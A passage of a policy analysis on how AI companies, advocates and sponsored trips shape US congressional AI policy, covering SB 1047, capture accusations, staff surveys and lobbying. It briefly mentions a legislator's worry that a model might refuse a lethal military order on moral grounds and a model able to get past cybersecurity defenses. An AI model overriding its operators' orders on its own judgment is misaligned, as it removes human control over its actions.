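On August 15 Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House raised similar objections with Governor Gavin Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) names the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed," according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Some people suspected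 a personal motive because Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections.

After the state assembly amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the assembly's speaker that the bill had improved but should still fail. They argued that small firms would find it harder to compete, and that the few large firms covered by the law might learn to manipulate the regulatory process. They thought the federal government could better prevent AI-assisted weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. They also warned that the American lead over China was not guaranteed.

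Industry groups made several of the same points. SIIA (2024), writing with the Consumer Technology Association and others, told Newsom that the bill would damage innovation, California's economy and national security. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers objected that it regulated "model development instead of misuse." The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies criticized the liability rules and the shutdown requirement. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies." OpenAI, Meta and Google also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill.

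The resemblance doesn't prove that the members took their arguments from companies. Lofgren first wrote more than three weeks before SIIA's letter, although investors such as Y Combinator had criticized the bill earlier. Lofgren and Eshoo also cited congressional testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist and severe critic of the AI industry. They said they had relied on the committee's Democratic staff, who routinely consulted both academics and companies. Only the staff's notes and correspondence could show how much of the members' argument came from each group.

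Some of the members' objections were weak. Lofgren wrote that nobody would build a product on a model whose developer could "pull the plug at any time." But the shutdown requirement applied only to models a developer still controlled, and companies that sell access to a model over the internet can already cut customers off. When she raised neglected harms, she overlooked the legislature's other AI bills. Newsom signed 17 of them that year, including bills on deepfakes and labeling, a lawyer at DLA Piper told Roll Call. Her concern about immature tests was stronger, since a company can't reliably certify that a model is safe if nobody knows how to measure the danger.

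Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. His main stated reason was that it covered even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. IBM had made a similar argument to the Senate. Marc Andreessen thanked him for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline." Wiener said that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

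Lofgren had argued that the federal government should handle the subject, and safety advocates tried to hold her and her colleagues to that. MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, describes a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The group asked the members to work for federal versions of the provisions they had praised, such as whistleblower protections.

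### Sincere fear or a bid for favorable rules

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*).

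Some evidence suggests that fears like Clark's are sincere. Altman's warning, which Blumenthal read back to him in 2023, dates from early 2015, months before Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he was not yet defending that company's position. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, resigned from Google to speak about the risks.

The usual reply is that sincere people can still serve a company's interests. One think tank leader told Wei and colleagues that actors with more selfish goals can co-opt a genuine supporter's position, deliberately or by accident. An executive may fear AI and also conclude that the safest policy is one the company can accept.

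David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. In Sacks's account, Anthropic frightens officials into adopting rules that it can easily satisfy but startups and open-source developers cannot. He was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

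Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

A week after the accusation, Amodei (2025) answered more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly, but that it still preferred a single national standard. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the law's exemption for smaller companies, and that startups were among its most important customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us." On China, he considered American chip exports a greater danger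 than a state law, and he added that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

On SB 53, Amodei had the stronger argument, since the law spares newcomers and covers Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. But a subtler version of Sacks's charge still stands. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would avoid new costs while competitors had to catch up. Anthropic had published a safety plan in 2023, two years before SB 53 required one.

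The accusation of capture can also serve a business interest. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives that name to crying "capture" to block regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusers, including Andreessen Horowitz. Accusers with a business interest can still be right about the danger of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would invite capture, which could happen without corruption. It adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out, which weakens the case that Anthropic's support for regulation must be strategic.

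### Promotion of the product

Another suspicion is that warnings are a form of advertising. A system that might help someone build a weapon sounds like one that could also transform a business, and describing the danger makes a company look responsible. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that some companies take part in policy "to look good." Lofgren and Eshoo also worried about inflated claims. They wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The paper they cited was about whether new abilities appear suddenly, so it doesn't settle how capable the models were.

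Some people in the industry think the warnings are bad for business. Fortune reported that one of Amodei's critics blamed him for adding to the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centers. The critic feared that this was making business harder for AI companies and asked Amodei to be more positive. The complaint doesn't refute the suspicion that the warnings are advertising, because they could alienate voters while impressing investors or military buyers.

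### Distraction from present harms

Lofgren complained that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical dangers, and many academic critics have a similar worry. They argue that legislators who spend their time on extinction have less time for discrimination, surveillance and working conditions. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that attention to text and image generation lets companies avoid questions about policing and military uses.

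The California session of 2024 shows that a legislature can work on both. It also counts against the idea that companies warn of catastrophe to avoid other rules, because several of them fought the bill that addressed catastrophe. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* takes their opposition as a sign of bad faith. It argues that much of the industry had welcomed regulation in general, then "pulled out the rug" when a narrow bill arrived. This criticism fits OpenAI well, since its chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency the year before. It doesn't fit Meta, which had not joined the call for licensing, or Anthropic's eventual position.

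Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extend the argument from warnings to safety research. They start from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described two ways to reduce the burden of a law. A company can avoid the law by changing what it does, as file-sharing services tried to do with copyright law, or it can change the law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge contend that technical work can serve either purpose.

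Synthetic data is one of their examples of avoidance, because a developer who trains a model on artificial records can argue that privacy law doesn't apply, since the records don't describe real people. Their examples of change include open-source releases, automated methods of aligning models with human values, and safety evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities.

Their account of evaluations is the most relevant to Congress. They argue that companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but describe the science as too young to support binding law. Under these commitments, a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 comment to the government. Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too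 early." On their account, more research makes the voluntary system look more credible and binding rules less urgent.

A legislator may reasonably ask why a test that a company relies on when it releases a model isn't good enough to require. But a company can consistently rely on a test and caution against requiring it, because a developer can revise an imperfect test the next month, while a statute might keep the same test in place for years. Anthropic also went on to support SB 53, so its call for caution was not opposition to all legislation.

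Yew and Judge analyze documents to show how safety techniques could weaken regulation. They do not claim that the techniques fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith, and they do not measure whether any lawmaker acted differently because of them. Their clearest example of a company getting what it wanted comes from Europe, where Google asked for an exemption for open-source software and the final AI Act included one.

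### Fellows in congressional offices

Opponents of the safety advocates made a similar charge about money. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was helping to pay the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the foundation's money. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI catastrophe as one of its priorities. Critics said the fellows would draw Congress toward remote dangers and toward licensing rules that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, with which the foundation had connections.

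Horizon replied that it chose fellows for their expertise, not their opinions, and that the congressional offices selected and supervised them. This answers the claim that donors give fellows orders, but it only partly answers the concern about selection, because a program can attract people with a particular outlook without asking applicants about it.

Wei and colleagues cite reporting that Google and Microsoft, too, funded key congressional staffers in the AI debate. Both arrangements are information subsidies in Hall and Deardorff's sense, but they may not affect policy in the way the funders expect. The former staffer in the interviews thought that more technical expertise sometimes made an office less likely to pursue the most extreme regulation. A researcher could test either charge by comparing the bills and hearing questions of offices with fellows against those of similar offices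 without them, before and after the fellows arrived.

### An interview study of capture

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about how companies influenced American AI policy. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, six US civil society experts or groups of experts, and four specialists from Europe and Britain. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The lead author showed each interviewee a table of possible forms of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

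| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which risks and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other direct contact |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or releasing favorable ones |
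| Status | 7 | Deference to executives' fame or technical standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence through sponsored content, events and personal ties |

Most interviewees who discussed the content of policy feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, which is the danger Sacks emphasized. One economist thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a leading model might cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy, though many were uneasy about the companies' influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law.

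The counts show how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The table of options may have reminded interviewees of channels they wouldn't have raised themselves, and the sample was neither random nor large. The interviews also predate the SB 1047 letters and the public fight between Sacks and Anthropic. They still provide useful evidence of private conduct, which is otherwise hard to observe. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private.

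### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The four explanations for the warnings can all be partly true, even of one person, but they lead to different expectations.

If a company is sincerely concerned about the dangers of AI, it should accept rules that burden it more than its rivals, and it should keep warning when that hurts its business. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese customers and its public quarrel with the White House are modest evidence of sincerity. Its support for SB 53 is weaker evidence because the company already did much of what the law requires. A stronger test would be whether it would support a rule that forced it to delay a profitable model.

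If companies warn of danger to win favorable rules, their private edits to bills would likely narrow their own duties or widen their competitors'. If they do it for publicity, the warnings would likely cluster around product launches and fundraising, and sales staff would repeat them to customers. The claim that the warnings are meant to distract legislators would be more plausible if the companies that talk most about catastrophe also worked hardest against bills on privacy or discrimination, and if legislators did less about those subjects as a result.

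The most useful evidence would be the marked-up drafts that companies send to congressional offices, compared with their public statements from the same week. These private edits are harder to obtain than launch dates or public statements, and lobbying reports don't include them.

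## 2024 to 2026: how members and staff learn about AI

Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, often hears from congressional aides who are still working out what a bill should do. In Transformer's June 2026 article *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, he describes aides whose boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Congress employs few people who can help these aides, so companies, trade associations, non-profits and universities do much of the teaching.

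### What Congress can find out for itself

Congress used to have more expertise of its own. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports over the next 23 years. A committee chair would request a study, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, would approve it. The committee received the full report, and every other member could read a summary. Congress abolished the office in the mid-1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

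The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks a modern version would cost closer to $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued with Graves in 2018 for a revival, points out that Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes. But voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to ask for more. Germany never closed its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out.

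GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take on the old office's mission, and it has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. But Noveck (2025), a professor who studies technology in government, told a House panel that committee staffs were roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at GAO and at Congress's research and budget offices had fallen by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. Members and their staff receive more than 81 million messages a year from the public.

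About 12,000 aides work in Congress, and their average age is 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Even an aide that age who also covers farming and veterans' health can compare an AI bill with California's SB 53, read a developer's published safety plan, look up who has lobbied, and ask the Congressional Research Service for a memo. But the aide can't test an unreleased model or find out how often criminals have misused a released one. When Amodei warned senators about biological weapons in 2023, he offered the details of his company's study only in private briefings, where an aide could ask good questions but could not repeat the study.

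Many aides now use chatbots to learn about policy topics. In April, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) published a survey by the consulting firm Penta Group in which 27 percent of senior staff said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. AI is now level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policy. The 2,060 respondents included people in the administration and federal agencies as well as Congress, so the rate among congressional aides alone may differ.

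Some of this use is careless. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that an aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defense bill. Luna was unbothered and said that most staff use such tools. Many of the tools come from the companies Congress is considering regulating. An aide could ask models from rival companies the same question about AI policy to get some idea of whether a chatbot's answers favor its maker, which a survey can't show.

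### Briefings that lobbyists call education

Outside groups do much of their teaching in briefings. A lobbyist, whose employer pays for the briefing, brings slides and a short paper to the office and presents them to a member or a few aides. Lobbyists interviewed for *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story on ABC News from before the November 2024 election, called this work education. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, said it was "the primary thing that we do." He said Congress wanted to learn and his group was "pushing on an open door."

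Safety advocates also give educational briefings. Varun Krovi, then a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that these briefings build trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill." The briefings are a clear example of Hall and Deardorff's information subsidy. They may also leave less of a record than ordinary lobbying, because a session that only explains how a language model works may not count as a lobbying contact.

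The lessons often came with a policy message. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who has made AI one of his main subjects, said that lobbyists' constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done." According to the story, most lobbyists wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown, even as the heads of some leading developers warned of catastrophe.

Academics struggled to be heard. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, compared the experience to explaining something to a neighbor in the front row of a heavy metal concert. His colleague Asu Ozdaglar said one reason was that universities lack the computing power to keep up with the companies' research. MIT has hosted lawmakers in Boston and briefed them in Washington, but academics complained that members were more willing to listen to well-known companies than to more impartial experts.

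Lawmakers and lobbyists told the reporter that the campaign had worked, since Congress had passed no law regulating AI. This is weak evidence, because a dispute over whether to override state laws could have stalled an AI bill without any briefings. Axios notes that the same dispute has kept Congress from passing a general data privacy law for years.

### Trips to company headquarters

Outside groups also pay for aides to visit companies. Unlike briefings, these trips leave detailed public records. A House aide needs approval from the Ethics Committee before traveling and must file forms signed by a supervising member within 15 days of returning. The forms list the cost, the speakers and a minute-by-minute schedule. Sponsors that employ a registered lobbyist face stricter rules and must explain why they need to pay for a second night in a hotel. Which companies host the visitors does not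 affect this limit.

During the August 2025 recess, congressional aides took sponsored trips to Aspen, Silicon Valley, Israel and Vietnam, not all of them about technology. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) uses travel filings to show that aides attended conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. The agendas usually did not include watchdog groups.

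The best-documented example is a three-day trip to Austin in May 2026. The sponsor was the ITI Institute, an educational non-profit whose parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The institute says its mission is to teach about the "tangible, everyday benefits" of technology. It invited nearly 80 House aides who worked on technology for committees, party leaders or individual members.

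Ten congressional staffers took an industry-funded trip to visit tech companies, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026). Three were lawyers for the Energy and Commerce Committee. Others included the legislative director of Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI task force with Valerie Foushee, and staff for the Republican whip and the committees on foreign affairs, homeland security and competition with China. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) gives the number as twelve, but Foushee's legislative director and one other staffer accepted the invitation but did not go.

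Over three days, the aides heard Google present its work on chips, data centers and driverless cars, and a policy director from Nvidia spoke at dinner. They toured an Amazon warehouse, Dell's AI lab and two semiconductor plants, owned by Samsung and Applied Materials. Over lunch at a baseball stadium, they learned how the major leagues use AI to track players and review calls. The University of Texas showed them its robots and a supercomputer.

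This was useful to aides who handle export controls or energy permits. The program included much less about AI risk. Cisco covered the security of AI systems and their training data, and the Amazon visit touched on worker safety and jobs. The agenda lists no session on the misuse of AI to build weapons or on loss of human control, and no speaker from a union, a consumer group or a safety organization.

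A senior counsel for the Energy and Commerce Committee wrote in a form filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that he wanted to learn about the uses of AI "from companies that work in this field." The institute spent $1,774 on his flights, hotel and meals. It declared that it alone had paid for the trip and that the companies had provided only briefings and access to their sites. The declaration does not cover the sources of the institute's own income.

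Obernolte and Trahan published their draft a week after the group came home, so most of the text must already have been written by then. The institute had invited two of Obernolte's aides, but nobody from either sponsor's office went on the trip. If the trip had an effect, it was probably later, when the Energy and Commerce lawyers were reviewing the FRONTIER Act.

Other sponsors have closer ties to lobbyists. A firm that raises money for Democratic senators set up the Innovative Future Collective, a non-profit, in December 2024. The group has taken House and Senate aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Moore (2026) found in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* that 12 of the group's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six had lobbied for AI companies or investors such as OpenAI and Andreessen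 Horowitz.

Center Forward, a centrist group, took House aides to Seattle in the summer of 2026. The group does not disclose its donors, but some have disclosed their own contributions. Salesforce reported giving it $70,000 in the first five months of the year, and Salesforce executives then briefed the aides on how Congress should set guardrails for AI, according to *Dark Money Group Sends Staffers to Tech and Pharma HQs* (Shaw, 2026). Center Forward invited one of Trahan's policy advisers for his "insights on negotiations for federal regulatory frameworks governing frontier artificial intelligence." Aides who accept such invitations may also teach the companies about Congress.

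### Fellowships and university courses

Fellows provide an office with technical knowledge for months rather than an afternoon. The Horizon program places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. Outside funders pay for the programs, which caused the 2023 quarrel over Horizon. Kosar thinks the programs do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself.

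The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff in Congress and the administration through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also helps sponsor a network for more senior officials, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

Universities run short courses, such as the annual boot camp for congressional staff at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Stanford University paid for the August 2025 session and told the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that AI oversight was part of every House invitee's job. One of the aides who traveled to the session worked for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who signed the aide's form.

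The syllabus, attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025), starts with the basics of neural networks, data and chips, then moves on to AI agents, jobs, health care, schools and robots. It also lists sessions on regulating large general-purpose models and a three-hour simulation of a National Security Council meeting in a crisis. Most speakers on the first two days were Stanford academics. They discussed dangers more than the hosts in Austin did, although the session devoted to risk was mainly about making systems such as driverless cars and autonomous aircraft reliable. A session on agents covered security flaws and how much control people should hand over.

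Company executives also spoke at Stanford. Policy chiefs from Google and Andreessen Horowitz sat on a panel about the role of business. The speakers at the main dinner were OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Friar co-chairs an advisory group for one of Stanford's research labs.

### A roundtable with members

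Members rarely have three days to spare for learning about AI. On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, with AI executives, academics and policy experts. The meeting was low-key but not secret. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article on the website of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, quotes the participants at length.

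Nearly every member had a different worry. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about fake pornography, and John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse a lethal military order on moral grounds. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, admired the technology and wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

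Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, then asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to pay for serious safety research. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the panel's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place.

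Many members were also worried by what Anthropic had recently disclosed about its Mythos model, which the company was offering only to selected customers because the model could get past cybersecurity defenses. They learned of the disclosure without a private briefing, and it shaped their questions. Law professor Spencer Overton reminded the members that constituents were looking to them, not to companies, for protection.

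### Experiments on legislators

The closest experimental evidence on whether this kind of teaching works comes from state legislatures. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six messages at random. Some contained a story, such as the false arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Others contained facts about AI and a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each of the three types had two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics.

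The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked the links or signed up for a webinar that December. Compared with the control messages, facts raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The researchers conclude only that stories worked as well as facts. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition with both parties.

These are relative increases. If 10 percent of offices had responded to the control message, for example, a 34 percent increase would bring the rate to 13.4 percent. Schiff and Schiff report in their account of the study that legislatures with more staff and money responded much more. Offices in states without AI laws also responded more.

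The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether a briefing could persuade legislators to put their names on a bill, which, unlike clicking on a link, is a commitment. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), uses experiments to study how legislators learn from staff briefings, colleagues and group discussion. He described one of those experiments to Matt Grossmann, who hosts a political science podcast.

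In 2015 Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each of about 75 legislators, who got a short research report and about 15 minutes of discussion. Because the bills were assigned at random, any extra support from legislators briefed on a bill was probably due to the briefing. The briefings gained one cosponsor for every 20 given.

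The following year he repeated the experiment and found that the effect on legislators' office mates was about 60 percent as large as on the people he briefed, or one cosponsor for every 33 briefings. Zelizer thinks the assistants, who shared a room and talked all day, passed the information on. One of his bills would have made scholarships fairer for student officers in training. Legislators liked it, but it cost money and did not pass.

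Frontier AI is a harder subject than veterans' scholarships. Zelizer chose bills that hardly anyone opposed, and he expects information to spread less on contested bills, where legislators already know more. His briefings also came from an intern who had no interest to promote. A congressional office hears from many lobbyists, some of whom contradict each other, and can consult party leaders and committee staff. These differences suggest that one AI briefing would have less effect in Congress than Zelizer's briefings had. The email study suggests the opposite in one respect, because the best-resourced legislatures responded most, and Congress has more staff than any of them. But that study measured interest in a think tank's material, and members can read about AI without changing how they vote.

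A study by Christian Fong suggests that information spreads among members of Congress. Fong looked at members who joined a committee mid-session and so began to learn about its subject. Colleagues who had often cosponsored their bills then voted with them about four more times over a session. They had already agreed on 73 percent of votes, so this closed a fair part of the remaining gap. If members of the Energy and Commerce Committee become their colleagues' guides on AI, an organization that briefs the committee well may not need to reach the rest of the House. Fong studied the effect of joining a committee, however, and did not examine briefings by lobbyists.

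Public attention may matter as well. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared 4.9 million Twitter posts tagged "#AI" with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, from 2017 through 2019. He used keywords to sort the posts by theme and counted them weekly. He then used a statistical model to estimate how much the two sets of posts rose and fell together, after allowing for trends in the members' own posting.

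In unusually busy weeks, when public posting was one standard deviation higher, members posted about 1.5 more messages than their average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. Posts about innovation and the economy rose 20 percent. Posts about ethics rose 13 percent and posts about competition with other countries rose 4 percent, but neither increase could be distinguished from chance. A second model, which looked for effects in later weeks, gave a similar pattern.

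Schiff warns against treating this as proof of cause and effect, since the same news could have prompted both groups to post. People who tag their posts "#AI" are also not typical of the public, and many probably work in technology. The weak result for ethics is not good evidence that members ignored the subject. Members posted only about two messages a week on ethics, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. Ethics also rose from almost nothing to about half of their AI posts over the three years. The study did not measure lobbying.

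The effect of the trips would be fairly easy to test. If a sponsor had more volunteers than seats and chose among them at random, researchers could compare the later work of those who went with that of those who did not. Comparing the ten aides who went to Austin with the invitees who stayed home would be misleading, because the aides who went may already have been more interested in the industry.

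### What aides say they think

Surveys of aides are few and often small. Two come from CNCT Capitol Pulse, a poll of congressional staff. HillFaith, a blog for people who work in Congress, reported them in *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* and *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*. A third is the Canvass, a monthly survey by the Washington news outlet Punchbowl News and the public affairs firm LSG, which covered AI in *The Canvass Capitol Hill*.

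| Survey | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNCT Capitol Pulse | Reported by February 2026 | Should the federal government, the states or both regulate AI? | Both: 57%. Federal only: 37%. States only: 3%. Presidential orders: 3% |
| CNCT Capitol Pulse | No date given | Should government or private industry regulate AI? | Government: 96% of Democrats' aides, 77% of Republicans' |
| The Canvass | April 6–24, 2026 | How likely is a federal AI framework to pass in this Congress? | Likely: 11% overall, 5% of Democratic aides, 18% of Republican aides |

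The first result stands out because Republican and Democratic aides gave almost the same answer while the White House was pressing for only federal rules. But the blog describes the popular option as "a reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation. If aides saw those words, some may have chosen the answer because it sounded moderate. The blog does not give the number of respondents for either CNCT survey.

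The headline figure in the second CNCT survey is also wrong, or at least misleading. HillFaith says that 86 percent of all respondents chose government, but it got that number by averaging the two parties' percentages. Among older aides 88 percent chose government, and among younger ones 94 percent did, so the overall figure should be between those two. The question also didn't measure how strict the aides wanted the rules to be.

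The Canvass has a clearer method, but its panel is a small group of senior staff who volunteer to take part. *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (Punchbowl News, 2025) had 85 respondents, only 22 of whom worked in the Senate. In a panel that size, 11 percent is about nine people. The question also measured what aides expected rather than what they wanted. In the same April survey, 43 percent thought Congress was likely to pass protections for children online, so the aides were much more pessimistic about AI than about technology bills in general.

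The latest survey with a known date is from April 2026. Aides answered it before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft and months before the November elections.

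## 2025: competition with China and the attempt to bar state AI laws

In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies asked Congress for rules. By the spring of 2025 most of the large companies wanted Congress to hold back on regulation and stop the states from writing their own rules. They most often cited competition with China as the reason.

Two events in January 2025 helped that argument. Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. Clark (2025) later told Congress in *Questions for the Record* that Anthropic's tests suggested R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six.

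### What companies asked the White House for

In February the White House asked the public what an AI action plan should include. It received more than 10,000 comments, including submissions in March from most of the companies that were lobbying Congress.

OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield AI companies from state AI laws in return for their working voluntarily with federal testers. It also wanted developers to keep the ability to train on copyrighted material, and argued that China would win the AI race if American companies lost that ability. Google also wanted the federal government to override state rules on frontier models. It asked for copyright exceptions and for export rules that burdened American cloud companies less.

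Meta mainly argued for open models, which it presented as the way to keep the world from building on Chinese ones. It also wanted the administration to declare that training on public data is lawful. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to set any rules for developing models and leave the states to punish harmful uses.

Anthropic asked for stricter controls on chip exports, more federal capacity to test models for national security risks, better security at AI companies and much more electricity, but it did not ask for relief from state laws. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, made most of the same requests to Congress in June, including one for 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027.

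None of the five asked for the licensing agency Altman had proposed to the Senate. Trump's plan, published on July 23, included something each of them wanted: support for open models, faster permits for data centers, federal testing for national security risks, and an instruction to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. That overlap is weak evidence of influence, because officials such as David Sacks held many of these views before joining the administration.

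### Altman returns to the Senate

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, his first appearance before Congress in two years. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he would worry less about killer robots knowing that the witnesses were "behind the wheel."

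| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A new agency should license the most capable models | A heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous" |
| Testing | The law should require safety tests, checked by independent auditors | Outside testing is "a critical part" of OpenAI's own process |
| Danger | "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" | The good will outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude" |
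| Much more capable AI | "maybe not super far" away | Artificial general intelligence during Trump's term |

By artificial general intelligence Altman meant, loosely, a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields.

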